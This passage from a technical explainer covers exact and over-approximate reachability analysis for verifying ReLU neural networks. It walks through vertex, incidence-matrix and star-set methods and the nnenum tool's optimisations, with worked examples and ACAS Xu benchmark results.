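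The algorithm ran on ACAS Xu property 1 with a limit of 24 hours for each of the 45 networks, on a 2.2 GHz Xeon machine with 40 processors available. It finished on 43 networks and reported that the property held on all of them. ExactReach timed out on all 45. Two over-approximating methods, MaxSens and Ai2, finished on all 45 but reported violations on every one. Most of these must be false alarms, because Reluplex had proved the property on 41 of the networks in 2017.

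This result is weaker evidence about corners and inequalities than it seems. If ExactReach follows the published algorithm, it cannot get through the $2^{50}$ combinations of the first layer, whatever description it uses. The rival programs were also Julia versions from a public collection, which may not be the fastest. Reluplex solved none of the 45 networks within 24 hours in this comparison, although its developers had published 41 proofs for the same property.

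The more informative result concerns merging. Zago and colleagues also built an over-approximation that replaces all the pieces after each layer with their convex hull, so that only one polytope remains. One would expect this to be faster than the exact method, and it was slower. The reason is visible in the number of corners at the start of each layer, measured on one ACAS Xu network:

| Layer | Exact method: sets | Exact method: corners in all sets | Single convex hull: corners |
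|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 | 580 | 323 |
| 3 | 149 | 2,502 | 313,286 |

Merging pieces into fewer sets can increase the work for methods that store corners. At the third layer, the exact method had about 17 corners per set, so a typical set had about 130 pairs of corners to test for edges. The single hull had about 49 billion pairs. A piece on one path never has more dimensions than the input set, which has five here. The hull of many pieces that lie at different angles in a 50-dimensional space can have far more dimensions, and its number of corners grows with them. Merging the pieces in groups of two or four gave 85,404 and 21,977 corners, which are between the totals for the exact method and the single hull.

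### A gap in the vertex algorithm

Zago and colleagues claim that their sets are exact, but the algorithm as printed doesn't guarantee this. To see why, consider a layer of three neurons, each receiving one input unchanged. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so the possible inputs form a cube. Where all three neurons are on, the output equals the input, so this piece is the smaller cube from 0 to 1, with eight corners.

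The algorithm finds only five of them: the original corner $(1, 1, 1)$, the three crossing points $(0, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, and the origin. It misses $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ because each lies in the middle of a face of the original cube, not on an edge. The convex hull of the five points has half the volume of the true piece. It leaves out the output $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, because each of the five points, and therefore every point in their hull, has a first coordinate no larger than the sum of the other two. No other piece contains that output, because only the all-on piece has points with three positive coordinates.

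The proof fails when it goes from one cut to several. After a single cut, the new corners all lie on old edges. But the cut also creates new edges along the new face, and the next cut may cross those, creating corners that aren't on any original edge. In two dimensions, the only such corner is the origin, which the algorithm adds separately, so the two-dimensional illustrations don't show the error.

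The algorithm as printed is not sound, because its sets can miss reachable outputs. The 43 verdicts on property 1 are probably correct, since they fit well with the 41 Reluplex proofs, but the printed algorithm does not prove them. The table's corner counts may also be too low. Cutting at one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each cut would fix the algorithm.

### Keeping both descriptions

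Updating the edges takes much less computation if the program also records which corners lie on which faces. *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses this record, the facet-vertex incidence matrix, to compute exact reachable sets. The matrix has a row for each face and a column for each corner, with a 1 where the corner lies on the face and a 0 elsewhere. For the five-dimensional box, it has 10 rows and 32 columns.

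The matrix replaces the optimisation problem for each pair of corners with a lookup. Two corners are joined by an edge exactly when no third corner lies on all the faces those two share. In a cube, for example, each corner lies on three faces, and two corners are joined by an edge if they share two faces.

The cube also shows how a split updates the matrix. Cutting at $x_1 = 0$ crosses the edge from $(-1, 1, 1)$ to $(1, 1, 1)$. The new corner $(0, 1, 1)$ lies on the two faces that the ends of this edge share, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, and on the cut, which becomes its third face. The cut creates the corner $(0, -1, 1)$ in the same way. These two new corners share the cut and the face $x_3 = 1$, so the lookup finds an edge between them that the original cube didn't have. The next cut, at $x_2 = 0$, crosses this edge at $(0, 0, 1)$, one of the corners missing from the vertex algorithm above.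 A third cut, at $x_3 = 0$, produces the origin without any special check.

An affine map that merges no points changes the coordinates of the corners but not the matrix. If the map merges points, some faces may disappear, and the old matrix no longer describes the image. One solution is to have the matrix describe the linear region in input space, where no points merge, and to store each corner's current image alongside it. A neuron's input is still an affine function on the region, so its signs at the corners determine where to split.

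An earlier method stored even more information. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) treats finding the intersection of a polytope with a neuron's hyperplane as one of the main difficulties of polytope methods. It stores each polytope's face lattice, which lists the faces of every dimension, from corners and edges up to the whole polytope, and records which contain which. The program can then look up the edges directly and find the two-dimensional faces that a cut crosses, each of which produces a new edge. However, the lattice takes more storage. The five-dimensional box has 243 faces of all dimensions, and a ten-dimensional box has 59,049. The incidence matrix of the ten-dimensional box determines the whole lattice with only 20 rows and 1,024 columns of zeros and ones.

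The Python tool Veritex supports the incidence matrix, the face lattice and a third form called V-zono, according to Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. It offers both exact and over-approximate analysis. According to Shaddadi's code repository, *Veritex*, the tool reads networks in the ONNX and PyTorch formats and can plot reachable sets in two or three dimensions. It can also compute all the unsafe inputs and retrain a network to remove them, a method that Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*.

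In 2021 experiments, the same research group combined exact analysis with an over-approximation in a depth-first search, which finishes one branch of splits before starting the next. This ran about five times as fast as exact analysis alone and used roughly half the memory. The gain comes from the search order and the over-approximation together, so it doesn't measure how much faster corners are than inequalities. Corner methods are also still limited, because the input box of an image classifier has too many corners to list.

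### Two-dimensional slices

Storing corners becomes practical again for large networks if the input set is a two-dimensional slice. For example, the weighted averages of three photographs form a triangle, however many pixels the photographs have. With ACAS Xu, one can fix both speeds and the relative heading, and vary only the intruder's distance and bearing.

The difficulties with storing corners disappear in two dimensions. A polygon has as many edges as corners, and if the program stores the corners in order around the boundary, each edge joins one corner to the next. A line that cuts through a convex polygon crosses its boundary at two points, so one pass around the polygon finds both new corners. The cut turns a polygon with $k$ corners into two polygons with at most $k + 4$ corners in total. The program stores each corner's two coordinates in the slice and its current neuron values.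 It can map those values through the next layer even if the layer has thousands of neurons, and it needs neither LPs nor an incidence matrix.

The number of pieces also grows more slowly in low dimensions. One layer of 50 neurons can cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, compared with at most 2,369,936 for a five-dimensional space. Adding layers can still increase the number of regions exponentially, even with a single input, as in the folding network.

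The result is an exact map of the network's behaviour on the slice. Within each polygon, every output score is an affine function, so the boundary between two classes or two advisories consists of straight segments that a program can draw without sampling. On a one-dimensional slice, every piece is a line segment with two ends, so a program can also compute integrated gradients exactly. This method explains a classification by averaging the network's gradient along a line from a neutral input to the actual one. Most programs approximate the average from sample points, but the gradient is constant on each linear piece, so the exact average is a finite sum weighted by segment length.

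A proof on a slice covers only the inputs in that slice. For example, a proof for one pair of speeds and one heading does not cover a slightly faster intruder. The ACAS Xu properties need the full set, because no finite number of two-dimensional slices can fill a property's five-dimensional box. Slices suit one- or two-dimensional questions, such as how the advice changes as an intruder moves around the aircraft.

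## How do star sets carry an exact set through a network?

A star set avoids the eliminations that slow down halfspace descriptions by storing two things separately: a polytope of coefficients, and an affine map that turns each choice of coefficients into a point in the layer's space. Tran and colleagues define a star set in $n$ dimensions as

$$\{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

The centre $c$ is a point with $n$ coordinates, and $V$ is an $n \times m$ matrix whose columns are the basis vectors. The list $\alpha$ holds $m$ coefficients, which must satisfy the inequalities $C\alpha \le d$, called the predicate.

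Every polytope $Ax \le b$ is a star set with the origin as its centre, the identity matrix as $V$ and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate, so that $\alpha$ equals $x$. The same set can have several descriptions as a star set. For example, a box can also be described with $c$ at its middle, one basis vector for each pair of opposite faces, reaching from $c$ to one of the two, and every coefficient between −1 and 1.

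If the predicate only limits each coefficient to the range from −1 to 1, the star set is a zonotope. Cutting a zonotope in two adds an inequality that usually involves several coefficients, and a zonotope's representation can't include such an inequality. A star set's predicate can include any linear inequality, so a cut star set is still a star set.

### The operations

To apply a layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$, substitute the definition into $Wx + b$:

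$$W(c + V\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha.$$

Applying the affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ to a star set with centre $c$ and basis matrix $V$ gives a star set with centre $Wc + b$, basis matrix $WV$ and the same predicate. $W$ doesn't have to be invertible, so the formula also works for a map that merges points. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, $W$ is $50 \times 50$ and $V$ has five columns, so the update takes about 15,000 multiplications and no LPs.

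Intersecting a star set with a halfspace $h^\top x \le g$ works by the same substitution. The condition becomes $h^\top(c + V\alpha) \le g$, or

$$(h^\top V)\,\alpha \le g - h^\top c,$$

which is one new row in the predicate. The centre and the basis vectors stay the same. A split on neuron $i$ is a special case. Writing $V_i$ for the $i$-th row of $V$, the program adds $V_i\alpha \le -c_i$ for the off side and $-V_i\alpha \le c_i$ for the on side.

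A star set is empty exactly when no coefficients satisfy its predicate, so one LP settles the question. Two more LPs give the range of a neuron's input:

$$l_i = c_i + \min_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha, \qquad u_i = c_i + \max_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha.$$

In *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) state and prove these rules as formal propositions and implement them in C++.

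Some questions are harder to answer with a star set than with a list of inequalities on the points themselves. To check whether an output $y$ belongs to a polytope $Cy \le d$, a program substitutes $y$ into the inequalities. With a star set, it has to solve an LP to check whether any coefficients satisfy both $c + V\alpha = y$ and the predicate. Listing the faces of the set in the layer's space would still require elimination. Verification doesn't need this list, because a program can test for unsafe outputs by adding the inequalities of the unsafe set to the predicate and solving one LP.

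### What the coefficients mean

Neither the affine map nor the intersection introduces a new coefficient. If the computation starts with $\alpha = x$, then $\alpha$ still represents the network's original input after any number of layers. The predicate of each star set therefore describes a path's linear region in input-space coordinates, and $c$ and $V$ describe the affine function that the network computes on that region.

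Star sets save computation mainly by keeping the LPs small. A point in a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 coordinates, but the star set has five coefficients, so every LP has five variables. The saving shrinks as more inputs can vary. For an image classifier in which all 784 pixels can change, the LPs have 784 variables, which may be far more than the number of neurons in a layer.

Shared coefficients also preserve the dependence between neurons, which interval arithmetic lost in the example network. A star set stores the two neuron inputs as $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$, so the predicate rules out the impossible pair (2, 2).

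Star sets also lose no information when the ReLU flattens part of a set and merges points. Many coefficients then describe the same point, but the predicate still records which inputs led there, so a verifier can trace unsafe outputs back to all the inputs that produce them.

### The layer algorithm of 2019

Tran and colleagues process the network one layer at a time. The input to each layer is a list of star sets, which at the start contains only the input set. For each star set in the list, the algorithm

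1. applies the layer's weights and biases;
2. solves LPs for the lowest and highest value, $l_i$ and $u_i$, of each neuron's input;
3. leaves the set alone at every neuron with $l_i \ge 0$, since that neuron is always on;
4. sets the neuron's coordinate to zero if $u_i \le 0$, since that neuron is always off;
5. splits the set if $l_i < 0 < u_i$, keeps the on side as it is, and sets the coordinate to zero on the off side.

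Setting a coordinate to zero, which required elimination with inequalities, only means overwriting the $i$-th entry of $c$ and the $i$-th row of $V$ with zeros. In the paper's notation, a split turns the star set $\langle c, V, P\rangle$ with predicate $P$ into

$$\langle c, V, P_1\rangle \cup \langle Mc, MV, P_2\rangle.$$

Here $P_1$ is the predicate with the extra row for the on side, $P_2$ is the predicate with the extra row for the off side, and $M$ is the identity matrix with its $i$-th diagonal entry set to zero.

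The printed version leaves the handling of empty sets to the programmer. These sets can arise because it computes the ranges once, before any splits, but a split can narrow the range of a later neuron. Suppose two neurons receive $x_1$ and $x_1 - 0.5$, where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1. Both ranges include zero. After the first split, the second neuron is off wherever $x_1 \le 0$, so splitting that half again gives an empty set. The result is still exact, because an empty set contributes no outputs, but carrying it along wastes time. The program can test each new half with one LP and drop the empty ones, as Antal and colleagues point out.

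The star sets in a layer don't depend on each other, so several processor cores can work on them at once. On ACAS Xu network 2-8 with property 3, the computation took 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten and 31 seconds on 90. Going from one core to ten made it almost ten times faster, but going from ten to 90 made it only about 2.6 times faster. One likely reason is that the first layer starts with a single star set, so only one core has work until that set splits.

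The same procedure works for other piecewise linear activation functions. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, so the program multiplies the $i$-th entry of $c$ and the $i$-th row of $V$ by that number in the star set where the neuron's input is negative. If the function has $k$ linear parts, each neuron cuts a star set into at most $k$ star sets. To check the general algorithm, Antal and colleagues ran a version for arbitrary piecewise linear functions on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLU. In all 90 runs for properties 3 and 4, it gave the same verdict and the same number of star sets as the version written for ReLU.

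### The example network from start to finish

The example network's two neurons have inputs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The input square is the star set with $c = (0, 0)$, the identity matrix as $V$, and the four inequalities $-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1$.

The layer's weights give

$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

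This star set is the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, although its predicate is still the four inequalities of the square. The LPs give a range of −2 to 2 for both $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$, so both neurons are undecided.

Splitting on the first neuron cuts the diamond along the vertical line $z_1 = 0$. The right half is a triangle with corners $(0, 2)$, $(0, -2)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. On the left half, the program overwrites the first row of $V$ with zeros, which flattens that half onto the segment from $(0, -2)$ to $(0, 2)$.

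The second neuron splits both sets along $z_2 = 0$. The upper part of the triangle stays the same, and the lower part collapses onto the segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$. The upper part of the flattened set is the segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, and the lower part collapses to the origin. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same pattern for any two-neuron layer, where the ReLU keeps the quadrant in which both values are positive, turns two quadrants into line segments and sends the fourth to the origin.

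| First neuron, second neuron | Rows of $V$ | Inequalities added | Set after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0$ | triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| on, off | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0$ | segment (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off, on | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0$ | segment (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
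| off, off | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0$ | the point (0, 0) |

For the path where the first neuron is on and the second is off, the complete star set is

$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the six inequalities

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_1 &\le 1, & -\alpha_1 &\le 1, & \alpha_2 &\le 1, \\
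-\alpha_2 &\le 1, & -\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 &\le 0, & \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 &\le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The allowed coefficients form a triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which is the linear region of this path. The inequality $\alpha_2 \le 1$ and the two that the splits added are enough to describe it. The algorithm also keeps the redundant inequalities, because identifying them would take more LPs.

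The output layer adds the two neurons' values, so its weight matrix is $(1 \;\; 1)$. Multiplying it by the matrix above gives a new $V$ of $(1 \;\; 1)$, so $y = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, and $y$ ranges from 0 to 2 over the triangle of coefficients. As found earlier, two of the other three star sets give this same interval and the third gives the single point 0, so the union is the interval from 0 to 2.

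To check whether $y$ can reach 3 on the path with the first neuron on and the second off, the program adds the row $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -3$. The LP then has no solution, and neither do the LPs for the other three paths. If unsafe outputs began at 1.5, the row would be $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1.5$, and the solver might return $\alpha = (0.8, 0.9)$. These coefficients are a counterexample, since the network gives $y = 1.7$ for the inputs $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.9$.

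### How the star sets grow

A network with $N$ neurons produces at most $2^N$ star sets, though this limit is crude. Tran and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of each set. Each split adds one inequality to each half, so if the input set has $p$ inequalities, no star set has more than $N + p$, and the number of coefficients never changes.

Exact analysis is therefore difficult because of the number of star sets. Each one stays fairly small if the network has few inputs. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, $c$ and $V$ contain 300 numbers. The predicate has at most 310 inequalities in five variables, or 1,860 numbers including the right-hand sides. In double precision, a star set takes at most about 17 kilobytes, so a million would need up to about 17 gigabytes.

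Star sets for images are much larger. For the digit classifier with 140 neurons, the input box contributes 1,568 inequalities and the splits add up to 140 more, so the predicate can have up to 1,708 rows and 784 columns. A full matrix of that size takes more than 10 megabytes. A program can save much of this space by storing the limits on each pixel separately, since those rows are mostly zeros. The rows from the splits generally involve many pixels, so they don't compress in the same way.

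### One relaxed star set instead of many exact ones

Splitting isn't the only way to deal with an undecided neuron. Tran and colleagues also describe an over-approximate version that keeps a single star set for each layer. Where the exact algorithm would split, this version replaces the neuron's output with a new coefficient $\alpha_{m+1}$ and adds three inequalities:

$$\alpha_{m+1} \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_{m+1} \ge z_i, \qquad \alpha_{m+1} \le \frac{u_i(z_i - l_i)}{u_i - l_i}.$$

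Here $z_i = c_i + V_i\alpha$ is the neuron's input, so all three constraints are linear in the coefficients. In a plot of output against input, they enclose a triangle. Two of its sides are the graph of the ReLU between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the third is the line segment joining the ends of that graph. The program then sets the $i$-th entry of $c$ and the $i$-th row of $V$ to zero and adds a new basis vector that puts $\alpha_{m+1}$ in that position.

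For the example network, both neurons have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. The new coefficients $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ have the upper limits

$$\alpha_3 \le 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2), \qquad \alpha_4 \le 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2).$$

The output $y = \alpha_3 + \alpha_4$ can be as high as $2 + \alpha_1$, which has a maximum of 3. The relaxed star set therefore gives the interval from 0 to 3, compared with 0 to 2 for the exact set and 0 to 4 for interval arithmetic. Since an output of exactly 3 counts as unsafe in this example, the relaxed star set narrowly fails to prove safety. If the unsafe outputs began at 3.5, it would prove safety, but interval arithmetic still would not.

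The output of 3 occurs in the relaxed set at $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = \alpha_4 = 1.5$, but for the input $(1, 0)$ both neurons actually output 1. The first two coefficients still represent an input, but the new ones no longer have to equal the neurons' outputs for that input. A program can check whether an unsafe point in a relaxed star set is a real violation by running the network on the corresponding input. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron, but it can still be loose for several neurons together. In this example, each neuron outputs 1.5 for some input, but no input makes both output 1.5.

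The 2019 pseudocode contains what looks like a misprint in the third inequality. With the coefficients on the left, the right-hand side should be $u_i(c_i - l_i)/(u_i - l_i)$, but the pseudocode has $u_i l_i(1 - c_i)/(u_i - l_i)$. In the example, the pseudocode's formula gives −1 instead of 1, so no coefficients satisfy all three inequalities and the star set is empty. A program that copied the formula would therefore report the network as safe for any property. The rule in the paper's main text is correct, as is the version in Antal and colleagues.

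In the worst case, a relaxed star set gains $N$ coefficients and $3N$ inequalities. For an ACAS Xu network, it would end up with 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities, compared with five coefficients and 310 inequalities for each exact star set. The relaxed method solves far fewer LPs, but they grow with each layer.

Antal and colleagues tested both methods on 13 ACAS Xu networks with property 4, using a cluster node with Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processors.

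| | Exact star sets | Relaxed star set |
|---|---|---|
| Star sets at the end | 542 to 13,143 | 1 |
| Coefficients in each | 5 | 33 to 102 |
| Threads | 8 | 1 |
| Time per network | 5 to 183 seconds | 1 to 34 seconds |
| Networks proved safe | 12 | 7 |

The exact method found that the remaining network violates the property. The relaxed method could not reach a verdict on that network or on five safe ones. On network 2-8, the relaxed method ended with 102 coefficients, so it treated 97 neurons as undecided. If all 97 had split freely, there would be about $10^{29}$ star sets, but the exact method produced only 1,805, fewer than 11 freely splitting neurons could produce. The difference arises partly because relaxed bounds are looser, so some of those neurons would not have been undecided in an exact computation. The rest comes from combinations of splits that no input can produce.

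The relaxed method can also be slower than the exact one. In another test, Antal and colleagues removed the upper limit on the speed of one's own aircraft. On network 2-4, the exact method then took 190 seconds instead of 12 and produced 16,687 star sets instead of 913, but it still proved the property. The relaxed method took 624 seconds instead of 8 and could not prove the property on this or any other network in the test. An unbounded input leaves some of the relaxed neurons' outputs without an upper limit, and these unbounded outputs affect all later layers. An exact split leaves only one half unbounded, so nearly all the star sets remain bounded. This is a stress test, since real aircraft have limited speeds.

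All 17 ACAS Xu cases in the 2019 experiments are safe. The relaxed star set proved 14 of them, zonotopes proved five, and DeepPoly, which uses only one of the triangle's two lower sides for each neuron, proved six. The researchers had rewritten zonotopes and DeepPoly in their own toolbox, so the running times may not reflect the original programs. The three cases that the relaxed star set left undecided all concerned property 2, and the exact method proved them.

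### Star sets against polytopes

The same 17 cases allow a direct comparison of exact star sets with exact polytopes. The polytope method came from an earlier paper by the same research group, *Parallelizable reachability analysis algorithms for feed-forward neural networks* (2019). That paper computed exact reachable sets of ACAS Xu networks as unions of tens to hundreds of polytopes. Both methods used 90 cores of the 96-core Amazon machine, and the polytope method had a limit of one hour per case.

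| Cases | Polytopes | Star sets | How many times faster star sets were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, one network | timed out | 1,481 seconds | at least 2.4 |
| Property 2, five networks | timed out on all five | 18 to 77 seconds | at least 47 to at least 202 |
| Property 3, ten networks | 233 to 2,759 seconds | 6 to 41 seconds | 36 to 80 |
| Property 3, network 2-2 | timed out | 44 seconds | at least 82 |

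Tran and colleagues summarise this as an average speed-up of more than 70. That figure combines measured ratios with minimum values for the timeouts, which they calculated by dividing the one-hour limit by the star-set time. The average is about 50 for the ten cases that both methods finished. Adding the minimum values for six of the seven timeouts raises it to about 69, so the published figure is slightly rounded up. The published figure leaves out property 1, for which the paper gives no ratio. The real average could be much higher, because nobody knows how long the seven unfinished polytope computations would have taken.

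This is better evidence about the choice of description than the later comparison between corners and ExactReach, because both methods ran on the same machine with the same number of cores. Tran and colleagues attribute the gain to faster affine maps and intersections, which is consistent with the operations described above, and to their algorithm skipping neurons that never switch off. The experiments do not separate the two effects, so some of the speed-up may come from skipping neurons rather than from using star sets.

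Even with star sets, computing the reachable set took about 95% of the time, and checking it against the unsafe outputs took only about 5%. A faster program therefore has to spend less time finding neuron ranges and splitting sets.

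## How does nnenum make exact enumeration fast?

In 2020, Bak and colleagues introduced geometric path enumeration, a method that reduces the time spent finding neuron ranges and splitting sets. Their program, nnenum (for "neural network enumeration"), follows the same paths through the network as the earlier code and produces the same pieces, but it copies less data and solves far fewer LPs.

### The waiting list

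nnenum keeps a list of star sets that are partway through the network. Each entry consists of a star set, the layer it has reached and the next neuron to process. At first the list holds only the input set. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Take one entry off the list.
2. If the star set is at the start of a layer, apply the layer's weights and biases.
3. Find out which signs the next neuron's input can have on this star set.
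4. Apply the ReLU to that neuron, splitting the set first if both signs are possible.
5. Put the resulting set or sets back on the list, one neuron further along.

When a star set has passed the last layer, the program uses LPs to check it for unsafe outputs instead of returning it to the list. If it finds any, the search stops and the network is unsafe. If the list becomes empty first, the network is safe. The loop always ends because each step moves a set forward and the network has a finite number of neurons.

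nnenum tests each neuron on the set that the earlier splits have left, so it avoids the empty sets that the 2019 algorithm could produce.

### Depth-first search

The program can take entries off the list in any order. The 2019 algorithm goes layer by layer, which is close to a breadth-first search. nnenum always takes the entry that is furthest along, so its search is depth-first.

Both orders visit the same sets, so the result stays exact. On a safe network they take about the same time, because the program has to check every piece either way. On an unsafe network, a depth-first search can stop at the first unsafe piece, while a breadth-first search has no outputs to check until nearly all the work is done. For example, network 1-7 violates property 3, and switching to depth-first search cut the time to find the violation from 8 seconds to 0.7 seconds, most of which was Python starting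 up.

Depth-first search also needs much less memory. The list holds at most one waiting half for each neuron that has split on the current path, so an ACAS Xu network never has more than about 300 sets waiting. Each star set takes up to 17 kilobytes, so the waiting sets take up to about 5 megabytes in total. With property 2, network 4-2 has 484,555 paths, and storing a star set for each could take about 8 gigabytes.

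To decide a property, nnenum can also discard each finished piece after checking it. Computing the reachable set itself requires saving every piece and running the search to the end.

### Fewer copies and fewer linear programs

The simplest way to find a neuron's possible signs is to make two copies of the star set, add $z_i \le 0$ to one and $z_i \ge 0$ to the other, and use an LP solver to check whether each copy contains any points. If both do, the neuron splits the set. The baseline version of nnenum did this. The next version left the star set as it was and solved two LPs for the lowest and highest values of $z_i$, as Tran and colleagues had done. These LPs compute more than necessary, since only the signs matter, but avoiding the copies made nnenum about twice as fast.

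Solving LPs then became the bottleneck. In the talk *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) presents the later changes to nnenum as successive ways of avoiding LPs.

One of these is a sample point, which nnenum stores with each star set and carries through the same operations as the set. If the neuron's input is positive at this point, the neuron is on somewhere in the set, so nnenum only needs to solve an LP for the minimum input. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is always on. If it is negative, the neuron splits the set. When the sample value is negative, nnenum solves only for the maximum. It needs both LPs only when the sample value is exactly zero.

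After a split, each half needs its own sample point. The program already has both, because the old sample lies in one half and the point where the LP found the opposite sign lies in the other.

In the example network, take the sample point $(0.5, 0)$. The first neuron's input $x_1 + x_2$ is 0.5 there, and one LP finds the minimum of −2 at $(-1, -1)$. The program splits the square, keeping $(0.5, 0)$ as the sample for the on half and using $(-1, -1)$ for the off half. On the on half, the second neuron's input $x_1 - x_2$ is 0.5 at the sample, so one LP is enough. On the off half, that input is zero at the sample, so the program solves two LPs. This makes four LPs in total instead of six. Starting from the centre of the square, where both neurons' inputs are zero, would have taken all six.

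### A zonotope that avoids the remaining LP

nnenum can often avoid even the single LP by keeping a zonotope that contains each star set. If the input set is a box, as it is for ACAS Xu, both the zonotope and the star set start as that box. nnenum then applies the same affine maps to both and sets the same coordinates to zero. At a split, only the star set gains the new inequality, so the zonotope still contains the star set but may be larger.

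The two share a centre $c$ and basis matrix $V$, so the program stores these only once. The zonotope adds just a lower limit $p_j$ and an upper limit $q_j$ for each coefficient. The range of a neuron's input over the zonotope then takes only a few multiplications:

$$c_i + \sum_j \min(p_j V_{ij},\, q_j V_{ij}) \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; c_i + \sum_j \max(p_j V_{ij},\, q_j V_{ij}).$$

Each sum has five terms for ACAS Xu. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the same is true on the smaller star set, and the program needs no LP. If the range contains zero, the neuron may or may not split the star set, so the program uses the sample point and an LP to check. The program never splits a star set based on the zonotope alone, so the result stays exact.

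For the small input box $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$, $-0.25 \le x_2 \le 0.25$, the formula gives a range of 0.25 to 1.25 for both neurons of the example network. This range is entirely positive, so the program solves no LP.

### Testing a whole layer early

nnenum can test each neuron when its turn comes, or test the whole layer as soon as it has applied the weights. Suppose the 40th neuron of a layer is always on, and ten earlier neurons in the layer split every set. Testing it late means repeating the same test on 1,024 sets, while testing it early takes one test.

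This works because each half of a split is a subset of the original set, and a neuron's range cannot widen when the set shrinks. A neuron that has one sign on the whole set therefore has the same sign on both halves. For neurons that can still have either sign, the early test is extra work, because nnenum has to repeat it on each half after a split. Whether early testing saves time overall depends on how many neurons it shows to have only one sign, so Bak and colleagues settled the question by experiment.

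### Shrinking the zonotope after a split

The zonotope ignores the inequalities that splits add, so it becomes less useful as splits accumulate. nnenum can still use these inequalities to tighten the limits $p_j$ and $q_j$. As long as the box they define contains every allowed coefficient, the zonotope contains the star set, and conclusions drawn from it remain valid.

The LP version computes the smallest possible box by minimising and maximising each coefficient under the complete predicate. This takes two LPs per coefficient, or ten for ACAS Xu.

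The simple version looks only at the newest inequality, $f^\top \alpha \le g$, and solves no LPs. It starts from the corner $v$ of the box where $f^\top \alpha$ is smallest. Then, for each coefficient $j$ with $f_j \ne 0$, it moves along the edge of the box from $v$ until it reaches the boundary of the inequality, at

$$\alpha_j = v_j + \frac{g - f^\top v}{f_j}.$$

If this point comes before the other end of the edge, it becomes the new limit for that coefficient.

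Suppose a neuron receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ on the square from −1 to 1. Its on half satisfies $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and is a triangle with corners $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Moving left or down from $v = (1, 1)$ reaches the boundary when the changing coordinate is 0, so the box shrinks to the square from 0 to 1, a quarter of its original area. If another neuron in the layer receives $x_1 + 0.5$, its range changes from $[-0.5, 1.5]$ to $[0.5, 1.5]$. That neuron is now always on, so the program skips its LP.

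In the example network, both neurons are on where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. Together, these inequalities imply $x_1 \ge 0$, which would halve the box. The simple version misses this bound because neither inequality alone shrinks the box, as each still allows points on all four sides. The LP version finds it by considering both inequalities at once.

### What each change gained

Bak and colleagues tested the changes on the 180 ACAS Xu instances of properties 1 to 4, of which 135 are safe and 45 are unsafe. Each run had a ten-minute limit on a laptop with a six-core 2.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 32 GB of memory. The paper's text rounds the totals, so the counts below come from its appendix, which lists the time of every run. Each row adds one change to the row above, except that the simple version of shrinking replaces the LP version. The last three columns give times in seconds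 for individual instances.

| Version | Solved, of 180 | Property 3, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 2, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 2, network 2-7 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, with copies | 90 | 561 | timed out | timed out |
| Depth-first | 124 | 526 | timed out | 506 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 131 | 232 | 404 | 250 |
| Sample point | 147 | 116 | 159 | 85 |
| Zonotope | 147 | 80 | 165 | 96 |
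| Early bounds | 152 | 58 | 128 | 78 |
| Shrinking with LPs | 157 | 103 | 67 | 43 |
| Simple shrinking | 166 | 58 | 46 | 30 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 | 10 | 0.9 |

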